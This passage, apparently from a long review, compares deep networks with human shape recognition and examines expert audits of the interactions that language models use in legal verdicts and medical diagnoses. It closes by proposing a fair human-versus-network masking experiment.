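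Baker and Elder (2022) developed this into a direct comparison with people in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*. They cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, which keeps most of the local detail but spoils the overall shape. The altered animals should be harder to recognise from the arrangement of their parts, but almost as easy to recognise from local detail. They concluded that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to arrangement.

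According to SciTechDaily, changes meant to make the networks more like the brain didn't help, and no network accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials. Elder speculated that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

The flipped silhouettes have weaknesses as a test. Flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

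### Visual anagrams

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by using an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently. One pair, for example, shows a wolf and an elephant. The pictures cover nine kinds of animal.

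A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. A model that uses only which pieces are present and not where they are gives both pictures the same answer, so it always fails. Random guessing among nine animals succeeds on about 1.2% of pairs. The table gives scores on 72 pairs for some of the 86 models tested.

| Model | Type and training | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
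| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, sees only small areas | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, trained on category labels | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained on category labels | 23.6 |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary position coding | The same, with a different way of encoding where patches are | 51.4 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, trained without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained to match images with text | 77.8 |
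| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, trained to match images with text | 77.8 |

People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of the nine animals. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a line without giving the number, and say the best models approach it. The models had no such time limit, so the human score is only an approximate standard.

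General accuracy doesn't explain these differences. The ordinary ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model classify 76.4% and 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but their anagram scores differ by 54 percentage points. Training methods that make networks rely less on texture hardly raised the anagram score. The ranking of the models is reliable, since their scores on a set of 1,440 pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores.

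The results fit Elder's suggestion that training matters. DINOv2 learns to match its description of a small crop of an image to its description of a larger crop, which trains it to relate local detail to the whole. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learn to match an image with a sentence about it. But training isn't the whole explanation, because changing only how a transformer encodes position more than doubled its score. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract, states that transformers trained on category labels fail the test. This is too strong, because versions with other position codes solved about half the pairs.

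### From arrangement to interactions

The anagram test requires a model to be sensitive to the position of the pieces but not to combine them, so a high score doesn't prove high-order interactions. Suppose each piece adds its own amount of evidence for each animal, and the amount depends on where the piece is. A pointed black shape might count as an ear near the top of the picture and as a foot near the bottom. The score for each animal is then a sum over the 16 positions, with no interaction between pieces, yet it can differ between the two pictures.

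A further experiment suggests that DINOv2 combines information from distant image patches. Doshi and colleagues restricted one layer of this transformer at a time so that each patch could receive information only from others within one or two patches of it. This sharply reduced the anagram score when they did it in the middle layers. Allowing information only from more distant patches made little difference.

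The part of the network that gathers information for the final answer could still use every patch throughout the experiment. If the model only added up evidence from each position, it should still have performed well. Its answers must therefore depend on exchanges between distant patches, though the experiment doesn't show whether these involve two patches at a time or many.

The paper describes this result as U-shaped because blocking distant patches does the most damage in the middle layers. This curve is a function of network depth and is unrelated to the U-shaped curve of J^(m), which is a function of the number of visible patches.

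A network could use small features at the joins between pieces as a shortcut, since the joins differ between the two pictures. BagNets can detect features that cross the joins but can't relate distant parts of an image. Three versions of BagNet scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins alone don't seem to contain enough information.

### Accuracy and human-like mistakes

Two learners can be equally accurate and still find different pictures difficult. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) examined this by comparing the answers of 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, with published answers from ten people on 80 filled silhouettes. The silhouettes have no texture or inner detail, but their parts are in the normal places, so the task tests shape recognition, not sensitivity to rearrangement.

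Thirty-four of the models recognised more silhouettes than people did. The researchers then measured whether each model tended to fail on the same pictures as people, after correcting for the chance agreement expected from its accuracy. Only four of the 34 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level. The top four were all commercial models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people most.

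SigLIP, which did well on the anagrams, was more accurate than people on silhouettes, but its mistakes had little in common with theirs. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, was about as accurate as people and came close to matching their mistakes. A model can therefore recognise shapes well without making errors on the same shapes as people. The test used only 80 pictures and ten people, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain, but the overall gap between accuracy and agreement with people's mistakes is large.

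Two more studies find that newer models use shape better. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers (2026)* reports that most of the recent transformers it tested can separate an object from its background by shape, even when the textures are random. It did not compare the models directly with people. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* measures how dissimilar people find pairs of geometric shapes and compares this with how differently DINOv2 and an older convolutional network represent them. DINOv2 matched people better.

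**The difference that Baker and Elder found in 2022 was thus partly a limitation of the networks of the time.** The best image models have since closed most of the gap in accuracy, although most models still make different mistakes from people. People and networks are more alike when they learn a rule with exceptions, since both start with one feature and add combinations later. But that evidence comes from very small networks and a single type of category. None of these experiments varied how much of an object was visible, so they don't test the claim that people gain the most from a moderate number of patches.

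## Expert review of the interactions that language models use

A model can give the same answer as a person but for a bad reason. To look for such cases, researchers extract the interactions behind a language model's answer and ask experts which of them are legitimate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for legal verdicts in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, using the Shanghai group's AND-OR method. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), gives the experts' votes.

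### From a legal case to a reliability ratio

Chen and colleagues tested two general-purpose models and two legal models. The general-purpose models were Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which is a Qwen model of the same size trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The legal models were SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The tests used 100 random cases from each of two English and three Chinese collections. The general-purpose models received cases from all five collections, and each legal model received those in its own language.

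For each case, two lawyers with more than ten years of experience chose ten informative phrases as the input variables. The researchers ran the model on all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked phrases, leaving the rest of the text visible, and extracted the interactions.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three groups by majority vote. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the verdict, while irrelevant phrases, such as the time of day, are not. Forbidden phrases, such as descriptions of what somebody else did, could mislead.

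These labels determine which interactions count as reliable. An AND effect is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Each phrase in an OR effect gets an equal share of it, and only the relevant phrases' shares are reliable. The reliability ratio is the total absolute size of the reliable effects divided by that of all salient effects.

### A fight with an axe and a shovel

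In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly answered "assault" when asked about Andy's crime. The experts marked four phrases about Andy's acts as relevant, four about Bob's acts as forbidden, and "morning" and "had an argument" as irrelevant. The table lists six of the effects Chen and colleagues report.

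| Interaction | Effect on the score for "assault" | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | 0.47 | reliable |
| "bit" | 0.33 | reliable |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | 0.10 | reliable |
| "death" | −1.04 | unreliable |
| "with a shovel" | 0.93 | unreliable |
| "injuring" | 0.19 | unreliable |

For these six alone, the reliable effects total 0.90 out of 3.06, or 29%. Over all salient effects, the ratio was 41.5%. BAI-Law-13B, which also gave a correct verdict, had a ratio of 44.5%.

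Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM associates words such as weapons with verdicts instead of working out who did what. The large effect of the shovel supports this. But the three effects of Andy's acts add up to 0.90, while the three effects of Bob's acts add up to only 0.08 because "death" cancels most of the other two. The ratio ignores signs, so large effects that nearly cancel each other still lower it, even if they hardly change the score.

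The ratio also doesn't show whether the verdict would change if Bob's acts were left out. Suppose a reader is equally confident of assault when "bit", "with a shovel" or both are visible. Half of this single OR effect counts as unreliable, yet hiding the shovel makes no difference as long as "bit" is visible. The reader uses the shovel to guess the verdict only when Andy's own act is hidden, which is a much less serious fault than blaming Andy for Bob's act when the whole text is visible.

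### Results by model and by order

Chen and colleagues report that, across the five collections, more than half of the interactions were unreliable and the legal models had no clear advantage over the general ones. The ratios vary widely between cases. The table lists them for eight cases that both legal models judged correctly, in the same order for each model. SaulLM read the cases in English translation.

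| Misleading content | SaulLM-7B (%) | BAI-Law-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional words, such as "anger" | 76.9, 66.1, 35.3, 38.1 | 77.0, 87.2, 48.5, 32.6 |
| Another person's acts | 41.5, 67.8, 63.7, 52.5 | 44.5, 64.1, 31.9, 42.2 |

The averages are 55% for SaulLM and 54% for BAI-Law, so these cases give no reason to prefer either model. The cases aren't a representative sample, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and added emotional words to some of them to test whether the models would use those words.

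The researchers also measured how much of the total effect cancels because some interactions support the verdict and others oppose it. The figure was between 63% and 98% for every combination of model and collection except SaulLM on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where it was 30%. Chen and colleagues interpret cancellation as a sign of ambiguity or noise in a model's judgment.

When the interactions were grouped by set size, the low-order ones were the strongest, both overall and among the reliable interactions. Chen and colleagues say this challenges the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. **The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the models had no opportunity to reason step by step.** The prompt in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* asks for the charge in one word and supplies the beginning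 of the answer. The parity experiments showed that a model can replace one high-order computation with a series of low-order ones by writing down intermediate results.

The choice of phrases also leaves some interactions undetected. A lawyer judging Andy has to connect each act with the person who did it, but the names "Andy" and "Bob" weren't among the ten phrases that were masked. An effect that depends on both "Bob" and "with a shovel" therefore counts as first-order. Masking the names too would show whether the models' outputs depend on who did each act.

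### How the labels affect the ratio

The ratio depends heavily on how many phrases carry each label. The table gives the share that would count as reliable in two of the cases if the strength of a model's AND effects depended only on the size of the set, not on the labels. One is the axe case. In the other, Andy knocks Bob unconscious with a punch, and the experts marked four phrases as relevant and six as irrelevant.

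| Order of the AND effect | Punch case: no forbidden phrases | Axe case: four forbidden phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% |

The share for OR effects would be 40% at every order in both cases. Higher-order AND effects are therefore almost certain to count as reliable in the punch case and unreliable in the axe case, regardless of how the model works. This difference may partly explain SaulLM's ratios of 76.9% for the punch and 41.5% for the axe. The 41.5% is also close to what single phrases and OR effects would give for a model whose effects were unrelated to the labels. Researchers could correct for this by shuffling the labels among the phrases many times and reporting how far the real ratio exceeds the shuffled average.

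In another case, the reliability ratio was high despite a serious fault. Two men rob Andy at knifepoint, and SaulLM has to name their crime. It answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. Andy's occupation is irrelevant to the crime, so the change in verdict is strong evidence that the model decided for a bad reason. Yet the reliability ratio stayed between 81.4% and 84.2% for the judge, lawyer, policeman and volunteer.

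The labelling rule explains part of this. One of the effects that changed most was the interaction of Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", which fell from 0.22 for a judge to 0.06 for a volunteer. It counts as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and the occupation is classed as irrelevant rather than forbidden. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for high ratios during training, but in this example that could reward this interaction, which depends on the victim's job.

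### Agreement between the legal experts

The sixteen annotators included three people with more than eight years of experience as criminal trial judges and two master's students in international law. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* lists their votes on the 30 phrases in the axe, punch and robbery cases. All sixteen agreed on 21 phrases, and at least 13 agreed on each of the other nine. The votes give a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

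Agreement was high, but the experts had deliberately chosen simple, uncontroversial cases. Even so, three of the sixteen considered "had an argument" relevant to the assault, and three considered Bob's "hit" relevant to Andy's verdict. Agreement would probably be lower in cases where lawyers dispute the verdict itself. The experts also voted on single phrases, so their votes don't show whether they would agree about combinations.

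### Medical diagnoses

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked specialists to judge the combinations directly. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, four of them specialised in medicine. The main experiment used 500 structured patient records, with eight findings from each as the input variables. The model chose from a list of diagnoses, and the score for a diagnosis was its log-probability minus that of the strongest alternative. The researchers calculated Harsanyi dividends for single findings, pairs and triples.

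Five medical reviewers each judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model they came from. All five gave the same verdict on 77% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.82. The table shows the results after disagreements were settled, grouped by a provisional label a program had assigned.

| Provisional label | Valid | Questionable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the diagnosis | 29 | 1 | 0 |
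| Conflicting evidence | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Medical history or background | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse of an absent finding | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |

In the invalid interactions, "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma attack, and details of a rash increased support for a groin hernia. The sample deliberately included more suspicious cases than a random sample would, so 11 in 130 isn't an estimate of how often models use bad reasons.

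None of the 40 conflicting interactions was invalid. Liao and colleagues explain that evidence for pneumonia can properly lower the score for asthma, and that two findings may overlap. This is a good reason to doubt that cancellation in the legal models is mostly noise. It also suggests a rule based on labels for single phrases would be too crude for medicine, since a rash is irrelevant to diagnosing a hernia but important in diagnosing lupus.

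The medical results don't show the strong preference for low orders reported for law. Single findings accounted for 18.0% of the strength of the salient interactions, pairs for 27.5% and triples for 54.4%. Much of this increase comes from the number of possible sets, since eight findings form 8 singles, 28 pairs and 56 triples. The average effect fell from 2.98 for single findings to 2.16 for triples. The researchers measured nothing above order three, so the full distribution could look different.

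Finding the eleven invalid interactions, however, required examining combinations of findings. Examining single findings would have caught none of them, adding pairs would have caught only four, and the other seven required triples.

Many of the suspicious interactions also depended on how the researchers hid a finding. They normally deleted it from the prompt, but in a check on 200 records they replaced it with "not specified". This reduced the number of suspicious interactions per record from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of BioMistral's apparent faults may therefore come from the deletion rather than from how it uses evidence in a complete record.

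Liao and colleagues also removed suspicious findings from otherwise complete records. In one hernia case, removing the details of the rash increased the model's support for the correct diagnosis, although the reviewers had judged interactions between those details and the hernia symptoms invalid. In another record, removing a family history of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis had a very large effect. It lowered Qwen's margin for that diagnosis by 9.50 without changing its answer, and BioMistral's by 6.13, which did change its answer. Family history is a legitimate reason here, but these models may give it too much weight, which a label of "valid" or "invalid" doesn't capture.

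### Acceptable reasons and the reasons people use

Both studies compare models with a standard of good reasoning, not with how specialists actually reason. A judge may say that a victim's occupation is irrelevant and still be influenced by it. A doctor may accept a combination of three symptoms as a valid reason without ever using it. The experts' labels therefore don't show which interactions affect human judgments, or how many features those interactions involve.

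Researchers could give specialists the same masked cases as the models and record how confident the specialists are in each verdict. A lawyer who read all 1,024 versions of a case would remember details that some versions hide, so each version could go to a different lawyer. Four versions of the axe case, with "bit" and "with a shovel" each visible or hidden, would be enough to measure the interaction between the two in people and compare it with SaulLM's.

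## Does the evidence show a gap between networks and people?

According to its list of contributions, the 2022 paper by Deng and colleagues "clearly proves that DNNs and humans use different types of visual concepts". Its evidence is much weaker, because it compares measurements on networks with only a description of what people see.

### The claim about people

The table shows the comparison as Deng and colleagues presented it in their conference slides.

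| Patches already visible | What people gain from additional patches | What networks do |
|---|---|---|
| A few | Little information | Strong interactions |
| A middle number | Much information | Weak interactions |
| Nearly all | Little information | Strong interactions |

The last column comes from the J^(m) curves. The paper's only support for the column about people is its horse example, which includes numbers for the two ends (5% and 90% of the patches) but not how much a person gains at any point, or for which pictures.

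In the main text of their 2025 version, Deng and colleagues list five kinds of change from the conference paper, but not the removal of the comparison with people. Their new account of the measurements also fits poorly with the old claim. In their example, the two patches show a bird's head, which they call "easily recognizable" even with almost nothing else visible, while half-complete surroundings give hints that vary from case to case. They don't say whether they mean recognisable to people or to networks. But if people can recognise the head, they can identify a bird from two patches, though not from ten patches of grass, so a few patches sometimes give them a great deal of information.

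### Gains and changes in gains

A more basic problem is that the two columns measure different things. Let v̄(k) be the average score over all ways of leaving exactly k patches visible. The difference v̄(k+1) − v̄(k), the slope of the recognition curve, is how much one more patch adds to the score on average. The claim about people concerns this slope.

Interactions concern how the slope changes. Suppose we pick m patches at random as the context, and then a random pair from the rest. The context and the pair together form a random set of m + 2 patches, and the context with one member of the pair forms a random set of m + 1. Averaging Δv over all pairs and contexts therefore gives

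average I^(m) = v̄(m+2) − 2v̄(m+1) + v̄(m)

This is the slope at m + 1 minus the slope at m, which is the curvature of the recognition curve. The table shows an invented example in which people see a picture cut into ten patches and behave as Deng and colleagues describe.

| Patches visible (k) | People who recognise it (%) | Gain from the next patch | Change in that gain (average I^(k)) |
|---|---|---|---|
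| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 22 | −6 |
| 6 | 72 | 16 | −8 |
| 7 | 88 | 8 | −5 |
| 8 | 96 | 3 | −2 |
| 9 | 99 | 1 | |
| 10 | 100 | | |

These people gain the most from the fifth and sixth patches, where the average interaction is zero, so their middle-order interactions would be weak too. The match with networks isn't perfect, because these people's interactions are strongest at m = 2 and m = 6 and weaken towards the lowest and highest orders. Human recognition would have to bend more sharply near the ends to produce interaction curves like the networks'. Still, we should expect weak middle-order interactions from someone who learns most from a middle number of patches.

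The negative numbers in the lower half mean that the patches are becoming redundant, with each new patch adding less than the one before. J^(m) ignores signs, so it counts this redundancy as interaction strength. A network that has strong interactions with nearly the whole image in view may therefore be doing the same thing as a person who finds the last few patches redundant.

The slope depends on all the lower orders together. In the appendix to the 2022 paper, Deng and colleagues write the average score at each set size as a sum of average interactions. Subtracting the average score at one size from the average score at the next gives the gain from one more patch. When k patches are visible, this gain equals the average separate effect of a patch plus the sum of the average I^(m) for every m below k. A network with strong positive interactions at low orders can therefore gain a lot from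 each added patch at middle set sizes, even if its middle-order interactions are zero.

This argument is a deduction from the definitions, not a published result. It weakens the 2022 comparison but doesn't settle it. The formula uses signed averages, while J^(m) takes each pair's absolute value before averaging over pairs. If half the pairs interact positively and half negatively, J^(m) can be high where the recognition curve is straight. So the high values at the ends of the network's J^(m) curve are little evidence of the recognition curve's slope or curvature.

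The weak interactions at middle orders are more informative. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so if J^(m) is low, the curvature must also be low, at least relative to the strength of interactions at other orders. **This suggests that a network's gain per patch changes slowly at middle orders, not that the gain is small.** The conclusion needs some caution, because small changes can add up over a hundred patches, and the researchers sampled only pairs of nearby patches, whereas the formula averages over all pairs.

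Deng and colleagues already plotted accuracy on randomly masked images against the share of patches left visible, which is a more suitable measure. The slope of such a plot shows how much accuracy a network gains from seeing more patches, and people could take the same test.

### Percentages and log-odds

The comparison of interactions also depends on the scale of the score. For networks, Deng and colleagues use log-odds, although their definition allows any single output number. Experiments on people usually report the percentage of correct answers. Converting one scale to the other never changes which of two images is easier to recognise, but it can create or remove an interaction.

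Suppose that each of two patches adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, whatever else is visible. The patches then don't interact on the log-odds scale. The table shows the same scores as percentages.

| Other patches visible | Log-odds with neither, one and both | Correct (%) with neither, one and both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −4, −2, 0 | 1.8, 11.9, 50 | 0 | +28 |
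| About half | −2, 0, 2 | 11.9, 50, 88.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most | 0, 2, 4 | 50, 88.1, 98.2 | 0 | −28 |

In percentages, the interaction is strong at both ends and absent in the middle. The representation bottleneck has the same shape, but here the change of scale alone produces it. The example doesn't explain the network curves, since those use log-odds. But it means that comparing a network's log-odds with people's percentages could make two identical observers look different, or hide a real difference.

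The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned in 1978 that many interactions reported in memory experiments might disappear if the results were put on a different scale. An interaction between two parts is certain to survive a change of scale only if one part cancels or reverses the effect of the other. Exclusive-or always survives because switching on the second feature reverses the effect of the first. But if a nose only makes a mouth somewhat more informative, the interaction could disappear on another scale.

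### Recognising an object from part of a picture

Studies have tested how people recognise incomplete pictures, and some compare people with networks. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down. The "recognition gap" is the difference between the recognition rates for these two versions. If 90% of people recognise the first and 20% recognise the second, the gap is 0.7.

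*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ullman's team found an average gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs given the same images. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features that are critical for recognition and that these programs lacked.

But those images were at the limit of what people can recognise, not what the programs can. Funke and colleagues repeated the search but had a network, BagNet-33, choose the crops. At each step they kept the crop the network recognised best, and they stopped when its probability for the correct answer fell below one half for every smaller version. The network's gap was 0.99 on Ullman's original photographs and was also large on ImageNet photographs. An earlier study used images selected by a machine and found the reverse of Ullman's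 result, with a fairly large gap for a network and a small one for people.

The network's 0.99 doesn't show that it is more sensitive than people. That figure is a difference between two probabilities, and networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The human figure is an average over many people. If each person stops recognizing the object suddenly but at a slightly different point, the average falls more gradually than any individual's curve. The experiment does show that both people and this network can abruptly stop recognizing an object when a little more of the picture disappears, although they depend on different details.

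The recognition gap is a slope, so it is closer to the claim about people than any interaction curve is. It also complicates that claim, because people's recognition can change most steeply after much of the photograph has been removed, if the right piece remains. However, these experiments kept one connected region of each image. Ten patches scattered over a horse are much harder to interpret than a single piece of its head with the same total area, and random masking almost never leaves such a piece intact.

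Networks can also recognise objects from small regions. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* examined networks that could combine information only within a limited area. On the Sketchy dataset, whose images have little texture, enlarging this area beyond 47 by 47 pixels improved recognition only slightly. The paper estimates that the features needed for reliable recognition cover at most 4–5% of the image. Within that area, the networks used the spatial relations between finer details.

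The Bubbles method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, is closer to random masking. A person sees a face through a few small holes in random places, and the researchers calculate which visible places make a correct answer more likely. But the usual procedure adjusts the number of holes to keep accuracy steady, which hides how accuracy changes with the number of holes, the relationship that matters here. The usual analysis also scores each place separately, so it doesn't measure interactions. With enough recorded answers, researchers could look for interactions by comparing trials in which the holes showed both eyes, one eye or neither.

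Experiments on damaged images suggest that people may need less of an image than convolutional networks do, whereas the 2022 comparison suggests that networks extract more from a few patches. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people recognise partly hidden objects, objects in unusual positions and faces stretched to four times their normal width or height. Convolutional networks did much worse in such conditions. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a network can have strong interactions between two patches and still give the wrong answer. This is another reason not to treat interaction strength as a measure of how much a network can tell from a picture. According to the review, the largest networks cope better with damaged images but still make different mistakes from people.

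### Patches and the features people use

Even when scales and tasks match, interactions between patches may be the wrong units for describing human vision. Liu and colleagues, discussed earlier, say they don't think such interactions fit human cognition, although they grant that some look partly similar to human concepts. Two of them, Huiqi Deng and Quanshi Zhang, also co-wrote the paper that claimed a cognition gap a year earlier. If Liu and colleagues are right, a difference between the two kinds of curve could come from the units rather than from how people and networks see.

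In the ball example, a ball three patches wide covers about 7 patches of the grid, and a ball nine patches wide covers about 64. Checking that the whole ball has one colour is therefore an interaction of order 7 for the small ball and order 64 for the large one, though to a person the two checks are the same task. Liu and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the network has to use one interaction among all the pixels. It could add up evidence from matching neighbouring pairs, which would be less strict but might be good enough to recognise a ball.

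Relations between parts raise the same difficulty. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to identify figures made of lines and then saw two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the image but left every such relation intact. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first kind for it. Networks confused both kinds with the original, even after training on such relations. People seem to treat "above" as a single feature, but on a grid of patches the relation involves every patch that either line might cross.

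Our sense of what a task requires is also a poor guide to how a network does it. Funke and colleagues tested people and networks on whether a picture contained a closed outline among scattered open lines. People were right 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 was right on 99.95% of images like those it had trained on. The task seems to require following a line all the way round, but BagNet-33, which uses only areas of 33 by 33 pixels, got close to 90%. It could do this because open outlines often had a short edge with a loose end, which the scattered lines never had.

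The ResNet seemed not to depend on this clue, since it still did well when short scattered lines hid it. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the thickness or colour of the lines changed. So it was neither following the outline as a person would nor relying on BagNet's shortcut. The description of people looking at a horse has a similar weakness, because it starts from what the task feels like and assumes that a network should be judged by the same stages of seeing part, half and all of the horse.

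### The dispute over networks as models of vision

The gap between networks and people is a small part of a larger argument about whether deep networks are good models of human vision. Supporters point out that networks predict people's errors and brain cell activity better than other models. Bowers and colleagues reply that good predictions don't show that two systems work in the same way. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has a different mechanism.

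Bowers and colleagues particularly criticize Brain-Score, a collection of tests that rates networks by how well they predict responses in people and monkeys. Some of its data come from experiments that changed one property at a time, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings. But Brain-Score averages over these conditions, which discards information about why a network succeeded or failed. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks against controlled psychological experiments instead, and they argue that current networks account for almost none of the results.

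Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims for networks are exaggerated and that important differences remain. But they see any such difference as describing networks at one point in time. Earlier networks coped badly with distorted images and relied on texture, but some newer ones match people on many distortions and rely on shape about as much as people do. They also think it unfair to single out networks for failing psychological tests when, on many of those tests, no other model that works on actual images succeeds either. They think a model should both predict and explain behaviour.

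Some of the evidence supports the snapshot view. Earlier researchers had found that networks with up to six layers couldn't learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task that by definition depends on a combination. They suggested that the task probably needed feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same kind of problem, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 images, although the earlier researchers had used a million. With only 1,000 images, it still did worse on these problems than on problems about position. Even then, a fair comparison with people is difficult, because people come to the experiment with a lifetime of practice. The rise in anagram scores also fits the view of Wichmann and colleagues. The silhouette results instead support Bowers and colleagues, since many networks were more accurate than people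 but didn't make the same mistakes.

Bowers and colleagues are right about method, and their standard applies to claims of difference as well as similarity. Two systems can give the same results by different means, and they can also give different curves for reasons unrelated to how they recognise objects, such as the score or the masking. The 2022 comparison has no controlled experiment on people, so it can't distinguish these effects from a real difference in recognition. Its photograph results come from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so even a well-established gap might not hold for newer ones.

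### A fair test

People can't simply take the test that Deng and colleagues gave to networks, because it needs about 52 million masked images. Viewing each for three seconds would take more than 43,000 hours. Memory is an even bigger obstacle, because each photograph would appear in about a million versions, and anyone who has recognised the object in a photograph once will recognise it again from very little of the image.

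A smaller design avoids both problems. Researchers could divide each of 50 photographs into ten parts, giving 1,024 masked versions of each, and spread the versions over many participants. Each person would see one version of each photograph and choose from a fixed list of names.

The recognition curve is the easiest to measure. With 2,200 participants, each photograph would get 200 answers for each number of visible parts from zero to ten. The standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points for one photograph and about half a point for the average of all 50. That is precise enough to find where people gain most from an extra part.

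Measuring the interactions of particular pairs takes more people. With 20 answers for each version, the study would need 20,480 participants. It would also have to account for random error in the answers, which by itself would make middle-order interactions look weak, just as the random scores discussed earlier do. If half the people recognise each version, so that no parts interact, the estimated interactions would still have an average absolute size of about 0.18 at the lowest and highest orders and 0.02 in the middle.

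Researchers can avoid this by splitting the participants into two random groups and calculating each pair's interaction in each group. They can then multiply the two results for each pair and average over pairs to get the average squared interaction. The errors cancel because they are independent. This would also help with networks whenever researchers sample contexts.

The networks should be tested on the same masked pictures as people, with the same answer choices, and scored on the same scale, preferably in both percentages and log-odds. A single network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the fairest comparison for a group of people is a group of separately trained networks. Some of these should have been trained on masked images, since people see partly hidden objects every day. Researchers should also repeat the test with different ways of filling in the masked areas.

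Viewing time has no exact equivalent in a network that processes each image once. As Funke and colleagues recommend, the researchers should decide in advance what behaviour they want to compare. To study recognition at a glance, they could show each picture briefly. They should also divide the photographs in two ways, once with a regular grid and once along the parts people would outline, such as a horse's head and legs. If people and networks differ only when the grid is used, the difference probably comes from how the photographs were divided.

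The 2022 claim predicts that people in this experiment will gain most when about five parts are already visible, and that networks will gain most when almost none or almost all are. If both gain most in the middle, the proposed gap doesn't exist, even if their J^(m) curves differ. If people and networks gain equally as the picture grows but their pair interactions differ, they are combining different parts of it.
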